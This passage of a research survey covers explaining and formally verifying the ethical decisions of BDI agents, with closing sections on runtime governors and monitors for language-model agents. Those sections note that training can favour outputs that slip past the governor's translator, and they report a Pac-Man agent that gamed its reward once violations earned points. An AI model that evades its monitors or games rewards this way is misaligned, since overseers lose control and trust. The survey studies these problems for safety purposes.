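People who ask why something happened often mean why it happened instead of something else. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shortened explanations by dropping any reason that would apply equally to the alternative. The coffee agent gives six reasons when asked why it fetched its own staff card, including that Ann is out and that it prefers the kitchen to the shop. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, it gives only two reasons, that it has a card and that it prefers using its own. On 1,000 randomly generated programs, full explanations grew longer as decisions became more complex, but the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full ones had more than ten reasons.

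Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited through the Prolific website. Of 161 responses, 104 remained after he removed those of people who had failed attention checks or given inconsistent answers about trust. The participants read about three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. These were the median trust scores, out of 5:

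| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

(Another passage in the paper swaps the two figures for full explanations, which leaves the order the same.)

The difference between contrastive and full explanations was statistically significant for both machines, but neither kind differed significantly from giving no explanation. In two of the six decisions, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put them off.

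People preferred the contrastive explanation for two decisions and the full explanation for two others, and showed no significant preference for the rest. In one case, the program explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Readers may have been wondering why it flipped the pancake at all, but the contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves. Dennis and Oren's rover does something similar when it asks the human why it should have driven on.

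Trust is an awkward measure of success here because a good explanation ought sometimes to lower it. Winikoff describes the machines in the study as trustworthy, so higher trust was the right response. The study did not test whether an explanation would lower a resident's trust in a care robot with a bad ethical ranking.

### Explanations for different readers

A nurse and a programmer who ask an agent the same question need different answers. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns a Jason agent's logs into a narrative of events in plain sentences. When a user asks about one event, the tool picks out the events that caused it.

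The framework has three levels. For developers, the narrative follows the workings of the programming language. For designers, it covers only beliefs, goals and intentions. For end users, such as patients or residents, it should describe what the system is meant to do for them. The prototype covers the first two levels. The third needs knowledge of the application that the logs don't contain.

Other agents may need explanations too. Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, surveyed the existing methods and found that they mostly address people. They list what agents would need in order to explain themselves to one another:

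- a protocol for sending requests and answers;
- ways to collect the relevant events, either automatically or as the programmer directs;
- identifiers for the parts of an agent's state;
- adjustable methods for finding the relevant content and building an explanation from it;
- a common format that machines can read.

One use Beaumont and colleagues suggest is explaining why an agent departed from a norm. Such explanations would help Robin Hood learn the beliefs and principles behind Little John's gift before judging it, a problem Cointe and colleagues left open. Beaumont and colleagues have not yet built any of this.

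*ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) lets people talk to Jason agents in ordinary language. A large language model translates a person's sentences into the formal messages that the agents exchange, and translates the agents' messages back. ChatBDI can add this ability to an existing agent without access to its source code, by sending it extra plans while it runs. In the demonstration, a user asks an agent called Giacomo to build a house, and Giacomo holds an auction among building companies. The researchers did, however, add two plans to Giacomo's own program for this demonstration.

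The BDI agent still makes the decisions, so the language model cannot change why the agent acted, but it can change what the person is told. Gatti and colleagues warn that translations may be wrong and call for safeguards. A translation that dropped the "not" from "she did not consent" would reverse its meaning, and the person would have no reason to doubt such a fluent sentence. Gatti and colleagues also warn that adding plans to running agents is a security risk.

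### An explainer that works from the actual run

Winikoff's earlier explanations relied on a general diagram of the agent's goals and plans, with no record of time. If a robot picks up rubbish ten times, such a diagram cannot distinguish the third time from the eighth. In *AgentSpeaX* (2026), Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues therefore use a trace that records when the agent selected each plan, what it believed then and which steps it carried out. Their explainer handles agents written in AgentSpeak, the language that Jason extends.

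They also add two message types, AskWhy and TellWhy, which provide the kind of protocol Beaumont and colleagues had called for. An AskWhy message specifies a step, a time and, optionally, an alternative. The reply contains a set of reasons, each with its own time.

In their case study, a cleaning robot checks one location after another and carries any rubbish to a bin. When asked why the robot picked up rubbish at time 2, the explainer prints eight reasons. The robot believed that there was rubbish at its location at time 2 and none at time 1. It was pursuing five goals, such as taking the rubbish and making sure it had picked it up. It did not select the plan for moving on, because that plan requires a location with no rubbish. The answer describes the run accurately, but it uses the program's own labels, such as "ensure_pick_rec", and eight reasons seem a lot for such a simple action.

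The explainer is a working prototype in Prolog. For the case study, the team translated the Jason run into Prolog by hand, although another tool can already record the necessary information. The explainer does not yet fully cover plans that a new belief triggers, or built-in actions such as sending a message. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, takes a similar approach, using an AgentSpeak agent's trace, triggers and guards to explain why the agent did one thing rather than another.

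The way Jason selects plans would cause trouble for ethical explanations. Jason tries an agent's plans in the order in which they appear in the program and takes the first whose guard holds. The explainer reports earlier plans whose guards failed, but it mentions a preference only if somebody supplies extra information about preferences. Suppose the care robot's designer had listed "inform" above "keep private" because informing seemed more important. The explainer would report that the resident had fallen and that her daughter could be reached, but not that the resident had asked for privacy, because Jason never reached the plan that mentions her request. Only the order of the plans would reflect the ethical decision, so the explanation would lack the valuing that people in both surveys wanted most.

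### Tests with people

Of the BDI methods, only explanation by valuings and its contrastive version have been through studies with users. The others come with demonstrations.

| Method | People in the study | Decisions explained |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue between two traces | none | a rover's route, the order of inspections |
| Valuings | 109 in the first survey, 74 in the second survey's trust analysis | where to get coffee, how to get home |
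| Contrastive explanations | 104 | making pancakes, search and rescue |
| Narratives at several levels | none in the prototype's demonstration | a domestic robot's errands |
| Explanations between agents | none, not yet built | – |
| ChatBDI | none | hiring house builders |
| AgentSpeaX | none | picking up rubbish |

None of this work set out to explain ethical choices. A suitable test would give people a robot whose ethical ranking is sometimes sensible and sometimes plainly bad, and see whether an explanation helps them tell which. An explanation that made people equally content with both kinds of ranking would score well on trust but do more harm than good to the resident who had asked for privacy.

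## Which properties an ethical reasoner should be proved to have

Designers want to find a bad ethical ranking before a robot goes into service. To prove that a ranking is good, they first have to define "good", a problem Dennis and Fisher took up in 2024. The obvious property to prove, that the system always does the right thing, is hard to specify because people disagree about what is right in cases such as the runaway trolley, and small changes in how someone describes the case can change their answers. If nobody can specify the correct output, it is unclear what a proof should establish.

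### A house that its owners might have approved

Dennis and Fisher reject the common view that an ethical reasoner is correct by construction, and needs no further proof, if stakeholders rank their values, designers encode the ranking explicitly, and the stakeholders sign off on it. They cite the JUNO smart home, which would not evacuate after dark.

In the paper's simplified model, there is a fire and no daylight. Having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe is worth 10. People can leave only if they can see. The house follows the principle of double effect, which requires, among other things, that the total value of the consequences is positive and that nothing bad is a means to something good.

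| What the house does | Total value | Why the principle rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on the lights | −1 | the total is not positive |
| Tries to evacuate | 0 | nobody can see to leave, so the total is not positive |
| Both | 9 | the lights count as bad and are a means to safety |
| Neither | 0 | the total is not positive |

Because no option is permissible, the house leaves everyone inside. Each entry in the model looks sensible, and the researchers who built it missed the problem. At first they could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of having the lights on, so that having them on no longer counts as bad in itself.

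That repair alone would not fix the simplified model, because the principle also requires at least one intended consequence with a positive value. The only intended consequence of evacuating is that people leave the house, and the model gives this no value. Safety has a value, but the model does not list it as intended. The full program may contain the missing entries, but a stakeholder reading the simplified model would probably not notice that they matter.

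Notation can mislead stakeholders too. Dennis and Fisher write the unmanned aircraft's ethical policy as f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁, where f₁ forbids harming people and f₄ forbids damaging property. They define ">" to mean that violating the principle on the left is less serious. A stakeholder who read ">" as "matters more than" would think the policy put property before people.

### Two categories of property

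Dennis and Fisher therefore suggest proving two kinds of property. The first is that the program correctly implements its ethical theory, which usually means that it always picks the least unethical option according to that theory. Examples are the property proved for ETHAN and the proof that the humanoid robot breaks Asimov's third law only if every alternative breaks the first or second. That proof does not depend on whether the laws are good.

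The other category concerns whether the designers chose the right rules. The designers pick a scenario in which people agree on the answer and check that the system gives that answer. Examples are the fire property for the smart home and the emergency landing in which the aircraft landed on a public road only when there was no empty field.

This partly answers the question about dilemmas, because people can agree that a smart home should evacuate its occupants in a fire without agreeing on how to solve the trolley problem. Even in a dilemma, it is reasonable to require that the decision not depend on the order in which the program lists the options. Both arbiters in the 2021 governor could violate this requirement, the radiation robot's when two weighted scores tied and the smart home's when it approved several actions. Dennis and Fisher do not present their two categories as complete, and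 they ask other researchers to help identify the rest.

The claim that a robot is "verified as ethical" could mean any of three things:

- the program follows its encoding;
- the encoding expresses what the stakeholders value;
- those values are right.

A proof can establish whether the program follows its encoding. It can also expose a mismatch between the encoding and the stakeholders' values, but only in scenarios that somebody thought to write down. For the smart home, a scenario with a fire at night would have exposed such a mismatch. A proof cannot show that the values are right, because any formal definition of "right" would be another encoding that people could dispute.

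### Judging a decision by what the agent could foresee

Even "the least unethical option" is hard to define when outcomes are uncertain. ETHAN does not account for how likely each violation is, and adding up expected utilities requires measuring every good and harm on a single scale. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was flawed, given what was known at the time.

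Suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you lose the toss, you have nothing, but you can still defend the decision because you had an even chance of something far better. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you passed up that chance. So you should toss the coin, and you can decide this without working out how many apples a holiday is worth.

The program creates an argument for each outcome, claiming that the action was acceptable. An outcome of a rival action attacks this argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

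1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the rival outcome did not?
2. Was this action more likely to violate that principle than the rival action?

For utilitarianism, the questions become whether the rival outcome has more utility and whether the rival action had more expected utility. The 2023 paper swaps these two questions, and the later paper on planning corrects the mistake. For each action, the program adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that nothing attacks. This total is called the action's acceptability, and the program picks the action with the highest one.

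In the main example, a student asks a university library's computer for help the night before a test. The computer has data showing that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it would use the other students' data without their consent, and there is a 5% chance that they would find out.

If only passing counts, with a value of 1, the computer recommends the book. It still does so if the others finding out is worth −1, because the expected utility of recommending it is 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, against 0.30 for staying silent. At −5, the expected utility of recommending it falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, so the computer stays silent. The two options then differ by only 0.01, so the procedure still requires careful numbers when it uses a utilitarian theory.

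Kolker and colleagues then combined the value of passing with an absolute rule against misusing data. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the rule, so that action has an acceptability of 0. The computer therefore stays silent, which scores 0.3 because nobody can fault that choice if the student passes anyway.

This may be right for a test, but the result would be the same if the student were a patient with a 30% chance of survival without the data and a 99% chance with it. The program counts how often someone could object to a decision, not how serious the objections are. A designer who thinks saving a life outweighs data protection has to rank the two theories explicitly.

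### Whether to steal insulin

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, added such rankings and extended the method from single actions to plans with many steps. They applied it to a standard dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to take it.

In their experiment, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute period without insulin, and the next delivery is 200 minutes away. If he waits, his chance of surviving is about one in 90 million. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 20% chance of being caught. If he takes her insulin, she has a 10% chance of dying in each ten-minute period until he replaces it. He can also leave one of two sums of money, the larger of which has a 70% chance of covering the cost.

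The planner first discards every plan that another plan beats on at least one consideration and at least equals on all the others. It then compares the remaining plans by hypothetical retrospection. The score in the table, non-acceptability (lower is better), is the probability of an outcome from which someone could fault the plan, summed over the moral theories.

| Moral theories | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
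|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's interests, ranked equally | steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's interests first | steal | 0 |
| Carla's interests first | wait | 0 |
| Equal ranks, plus an absolute rule against stealing | steal | 0.237 |
| The same, but the rule allows theft with compensation | steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 reflects the cases in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But the score for the same plan falls to 0 when Hal's interests come first, so the objections must come from outcomes that are bad for Carla. The other scores also make sense on this reading. The rule against stealing adds 0.128. The rule about compensation adds 0.038, which is 30% of 0.128, and 30% is the chance that the money falls short. (The printed label for the last run ranks Carla's interests below Hal's. This does not fit the arithmetic and is probably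 a misprint.)

A proof that an agent always picks the plan with the lowest score would therefore mean something a person could check. However, someone has to supply the probabilities behind the score, and the method requires a lot of computation. The planner needed 52 to 77 milliseconds for this problem, which has only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

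### Checks while the agent runs

A logical agent with Costantini's self-monitoring rules also checks its decisions as it makes them. Some of the rules determine whether an action is allowed in the agent's current context and role. For instance, an agent that meets a criminal may shoot in a video game, but as an ordinary citizen in real life it may only call the police or defend itself. The agent takes the action only if the rule that permits it succeeds and no rule that blocks it succeeds.

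Other rules cover stretches of time. One example concerns a limited resource such as water:

NEVER (quantity < threshold)

The agent checks the supply at a set frequency, and if it runs low, the agent can block further use or allow only small amounts. Costantini points out that the supply might dip below the threshold between two checks, so the designer should make the checks more frequent or set the threshold higher than necessary.

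A rule meant to control the agent's goals shows how easily such checks can go wrong. It is supposed to make a learning agent drop any goal that its designer did not specify or its user did not approve. As printed, it has this form:

ALWAYS (G is a goal, and is not specified or not approved) ÷ drop G

The part after ÷ runs when the condition before it fails. Taken literally, the rule makes the agent keep its unapproved goals and drop the ones its designer specified and its user approved. Replacing ALWAYS with NEVER corrects this. A runtime check is itself an encoding, so it needs its own proofs and test scenarios.

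Costantini's one experiment measured how fast an agent could add up to 500 items to a queue and remove them while a rule kept out duplicates. With many items, the version with built-in checks ran faster than an equivalent program in plain Prolog. This suggests that the checks are fast enough to be practical, but the experiment involved no ethical decision.

### Obligations for systems with no ethics inside

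The systems that most need checking may contain no explicit beliefs or ethical rules at all. Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, state requirements for a whole system from the outside. They combine the operators for time, □ and ◇, with O for "it is obligatory that". Permission and prohibition follow from obligation:

Pφ = ¬O¬φ (φ is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory)

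Fφ = O¬φ (φ is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

A requirement that a system must never base a decision on gender could then read □F(decision based on gender).

They tried this on COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and on a system that predicts loan approvals. They derived statements from each system's data and predictions and gave them to an automated theorem prover. Both systems violated some fairness and non-discrimination properties and satisfied others. When a property fails, the method produces a counterexample that developers can examine.

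Such a check needs no access to the system's reasoning, so it can be used where AJPF cannot. But its result depends on the data and might change with a different group of defendants. Priya T.V. and Rao expect the approach to extend to language models in principle, but they tested only classifiers.

It also matters whether a property covers every possible run or only one. Ghosh and Smith's *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025) models an unmanned aircraft that has to take off from an airport with obstacles. The model checker answered most of the queries in under a tenth of a second, even with 40 obstacles. But five of the six queries test only whether some possible run exists, such as one in which the aircraft eventually takes off. An aircraft that took off in one run and crashed in all the others would pass that query. The algorithm removes forbidden moves while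 it builds the model, so they are already excluded when the model checker starts. A proof about ethics would have to show that the real controller never makes those moves.

### Formal Raising

Two proposals from 2026 would give formal ethics a larger role. In *Formal Raising*, Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump argue that an AI system should meet explicit ethical properties throughout its training, instead of having a governor attached at the end. Each property specifies what counts as a violation, what priority the property has, and whether it is a hard rule. Their program compares two actions much as ETHAN does, except that it rejects any action that breaks a hard rule if some alternative breaks none.

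The comparison was written in C and illustrated with five small cases. In one, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying above telling the truth but still records the lie as a violation.

In the sample settings, non-discrimination is a hard rule, while protecting life is only the highest of the ordinary priorities. If a rescue robot had to choose between saving one of two people by a criterion that counts as discriminatory and saving neither, the program would save neither. The five cases do not reveal this consequence, and someone could approve "never discriminate" and "life has the highest priority" separately without noticing it.

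If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a person can step in. This is more transparent than an arbitrary choice, but the tie may exist only because the encoding is crude. Since the program records whether an action endangers human life but not how many lives, it would report a tie between an action that kills one person and an otherwise similar action that kills a thousand.

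Only the comparison exists so far. Drechsler and Plump propose to turn its verdicts into examples for training a model, and to add timing requirements, such as authorisation before a dangerous action.

### Mechanical Conscience

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, replace yes-or-no rules with amounts. Each norm i has a score φᵢ, which is negative when an action violates the norm, and a weight αᵢ. The total violation is

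Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

A filter receives the controller's proposed action u₀ and replaces it with the action u that makes this sum as small as possible:

(u − u₀)² + ηΨ(u)

The squared term keeps the new action close to the original, and η sets how strongly the norms count.

The proofs establish that Ψ is zero exactly when an action satisfies every norm, that a best correction exists under mild conditions, and that giving the norms more weight in planning never increases the expected total of violations. None of these results guarantees that the corrected action obeys the norms. Suppose the speed limit is 30, the controller proposes 50, and the norm's weight times η is 20. The filter minimises (50 − v)² + 20(v − 30), which gives a speed of 40. This still breaks the limit, whereas Arkin's governor would have blocked the action.

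Batzorig and colleagues simulated four agents that moved to separate goals in a shared space, over 200 runs for each version of the filter.

| Norms the filter considers | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| each agent's own conduct | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| also the distance between each pair | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| also deadlock in the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% |

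In the second row, agents that each respected their own norms still had almost as many near-collisions as before. A proof about one agent may therefore reveal little about a group, which makes this the most useful result for choosing what to prove. The simulation does not show that this filter is better than other methods, because Batzorig and colleagues have not yet compared it with any.

They also add up each system's violations over time and call the total "mechanical guilt". Their long-term aim is for the expected total to approach zero as the system keeps running. But the total can never go down, so a system could meet this aim only by never violating a norm. An average per time step would be a more realistic measure.

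### When a language model chooses the actions

Almost all these methods start from symbols or numbers that correctly describe the situation. The program in *Formal Raising* receives a variable that is true if an action manipulates someone. Something else has to decide whether a message is manipulative, and Drechsler and Plump accept that a mistake there can make a formally correct decision inappropriate. Such judgments are harder when the governed system is a language model, because it can express the same intention in countless ways.

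A proof about the governor can still hold in this form:

□(B forbidden(a) → ¬A a)

One property to prove is that the agent never performs an action while the governor believes that action is forbidden. This can hold whatever model proposes the actions, as long as every action has to pass through the governor. But it does not guarantee that the governor will recognise every forbidden action.

The case for a symbolic check is strongest where an agent acts through software commands. A request to transfer money already specifies a recipient and an amount, so a rule that payments must first be authorised needs little translation into formal terms. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify a language model's internals with current techniques, and recommend specifying such commands and what the agent stores in memory. Designers can also change the rules without retraining the model,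 as with the normative supervisor for Pac-Man.

Many ethical requirements do not come in that form. An email to a permitted recipient may still contain a threat or disclose a secret. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes translating requirements from ordinary language into formal specifications as undecidable in general, which means that no program can do it correctly in every case. Its method breaks an instruction into small factual questions and turns those into logical conditions, which it checks against what the agent did. "Do not contact the client without the manager's approval", for example, could become three questions: whether the agent wrote to the client, whether the manager approved, and which came first.

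Small questions are easier to answer, but the errors add up. If a check needs ten answers and each is independently right 99% of the time, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time, so the verdict can be wrong even if the logic that combines the answers is correct.

Another approach is to check the learned model's choices directly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, check whether an agent trained with rewards has the right obligations, and adjust its policy if it does not. They work with simplified models of neural policies and with small grid worlds. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies model checking to a language model. The tool describes a state in a prompt, turns the model's reply into an action, and moves on to the states that could follow. It repeats this until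 it has covered every state the model's choices can lead to, then checks the result against a formal property.

This avoids having to trust a separate governor, but it works only if each decision depends on the current state alone. An assistant that remembers a long conversation has far too many possible states to check. The result also applies only to one model, one way of writing the prompts and one task, so a new version of the model needs a new check.

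Measurements so far support checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, but not relying on the check alone. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in simulated phone apps, an online shop and a household. Verification reduced the number of mistakes but did not eliminate them, and the paper recommends further safeguards for agents that act on real accounts. The study concerned erroneous actions in general. A checker can detect that an agent bought the wrong shirt by comparing the purchase with the order, but to detect manipulation it would first need a workable definition of manipulation.

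A language model also differs from the patrol robot with the failed sensor, because a broken sensor has no connection with the robot's rules and its errors are unlikely to favour forbidden actions. If developers train a model to complete tasks without triggering the governor, they may also reward wordings that the translator misreads. Similarly, the Pac-Man agent got itself trapped more often once a violation led to more points. Developers should therefore measure the translator's errors on the trained agent's own outputs, and again after each round of training, because a low error rate on ordinary text may not carry over.
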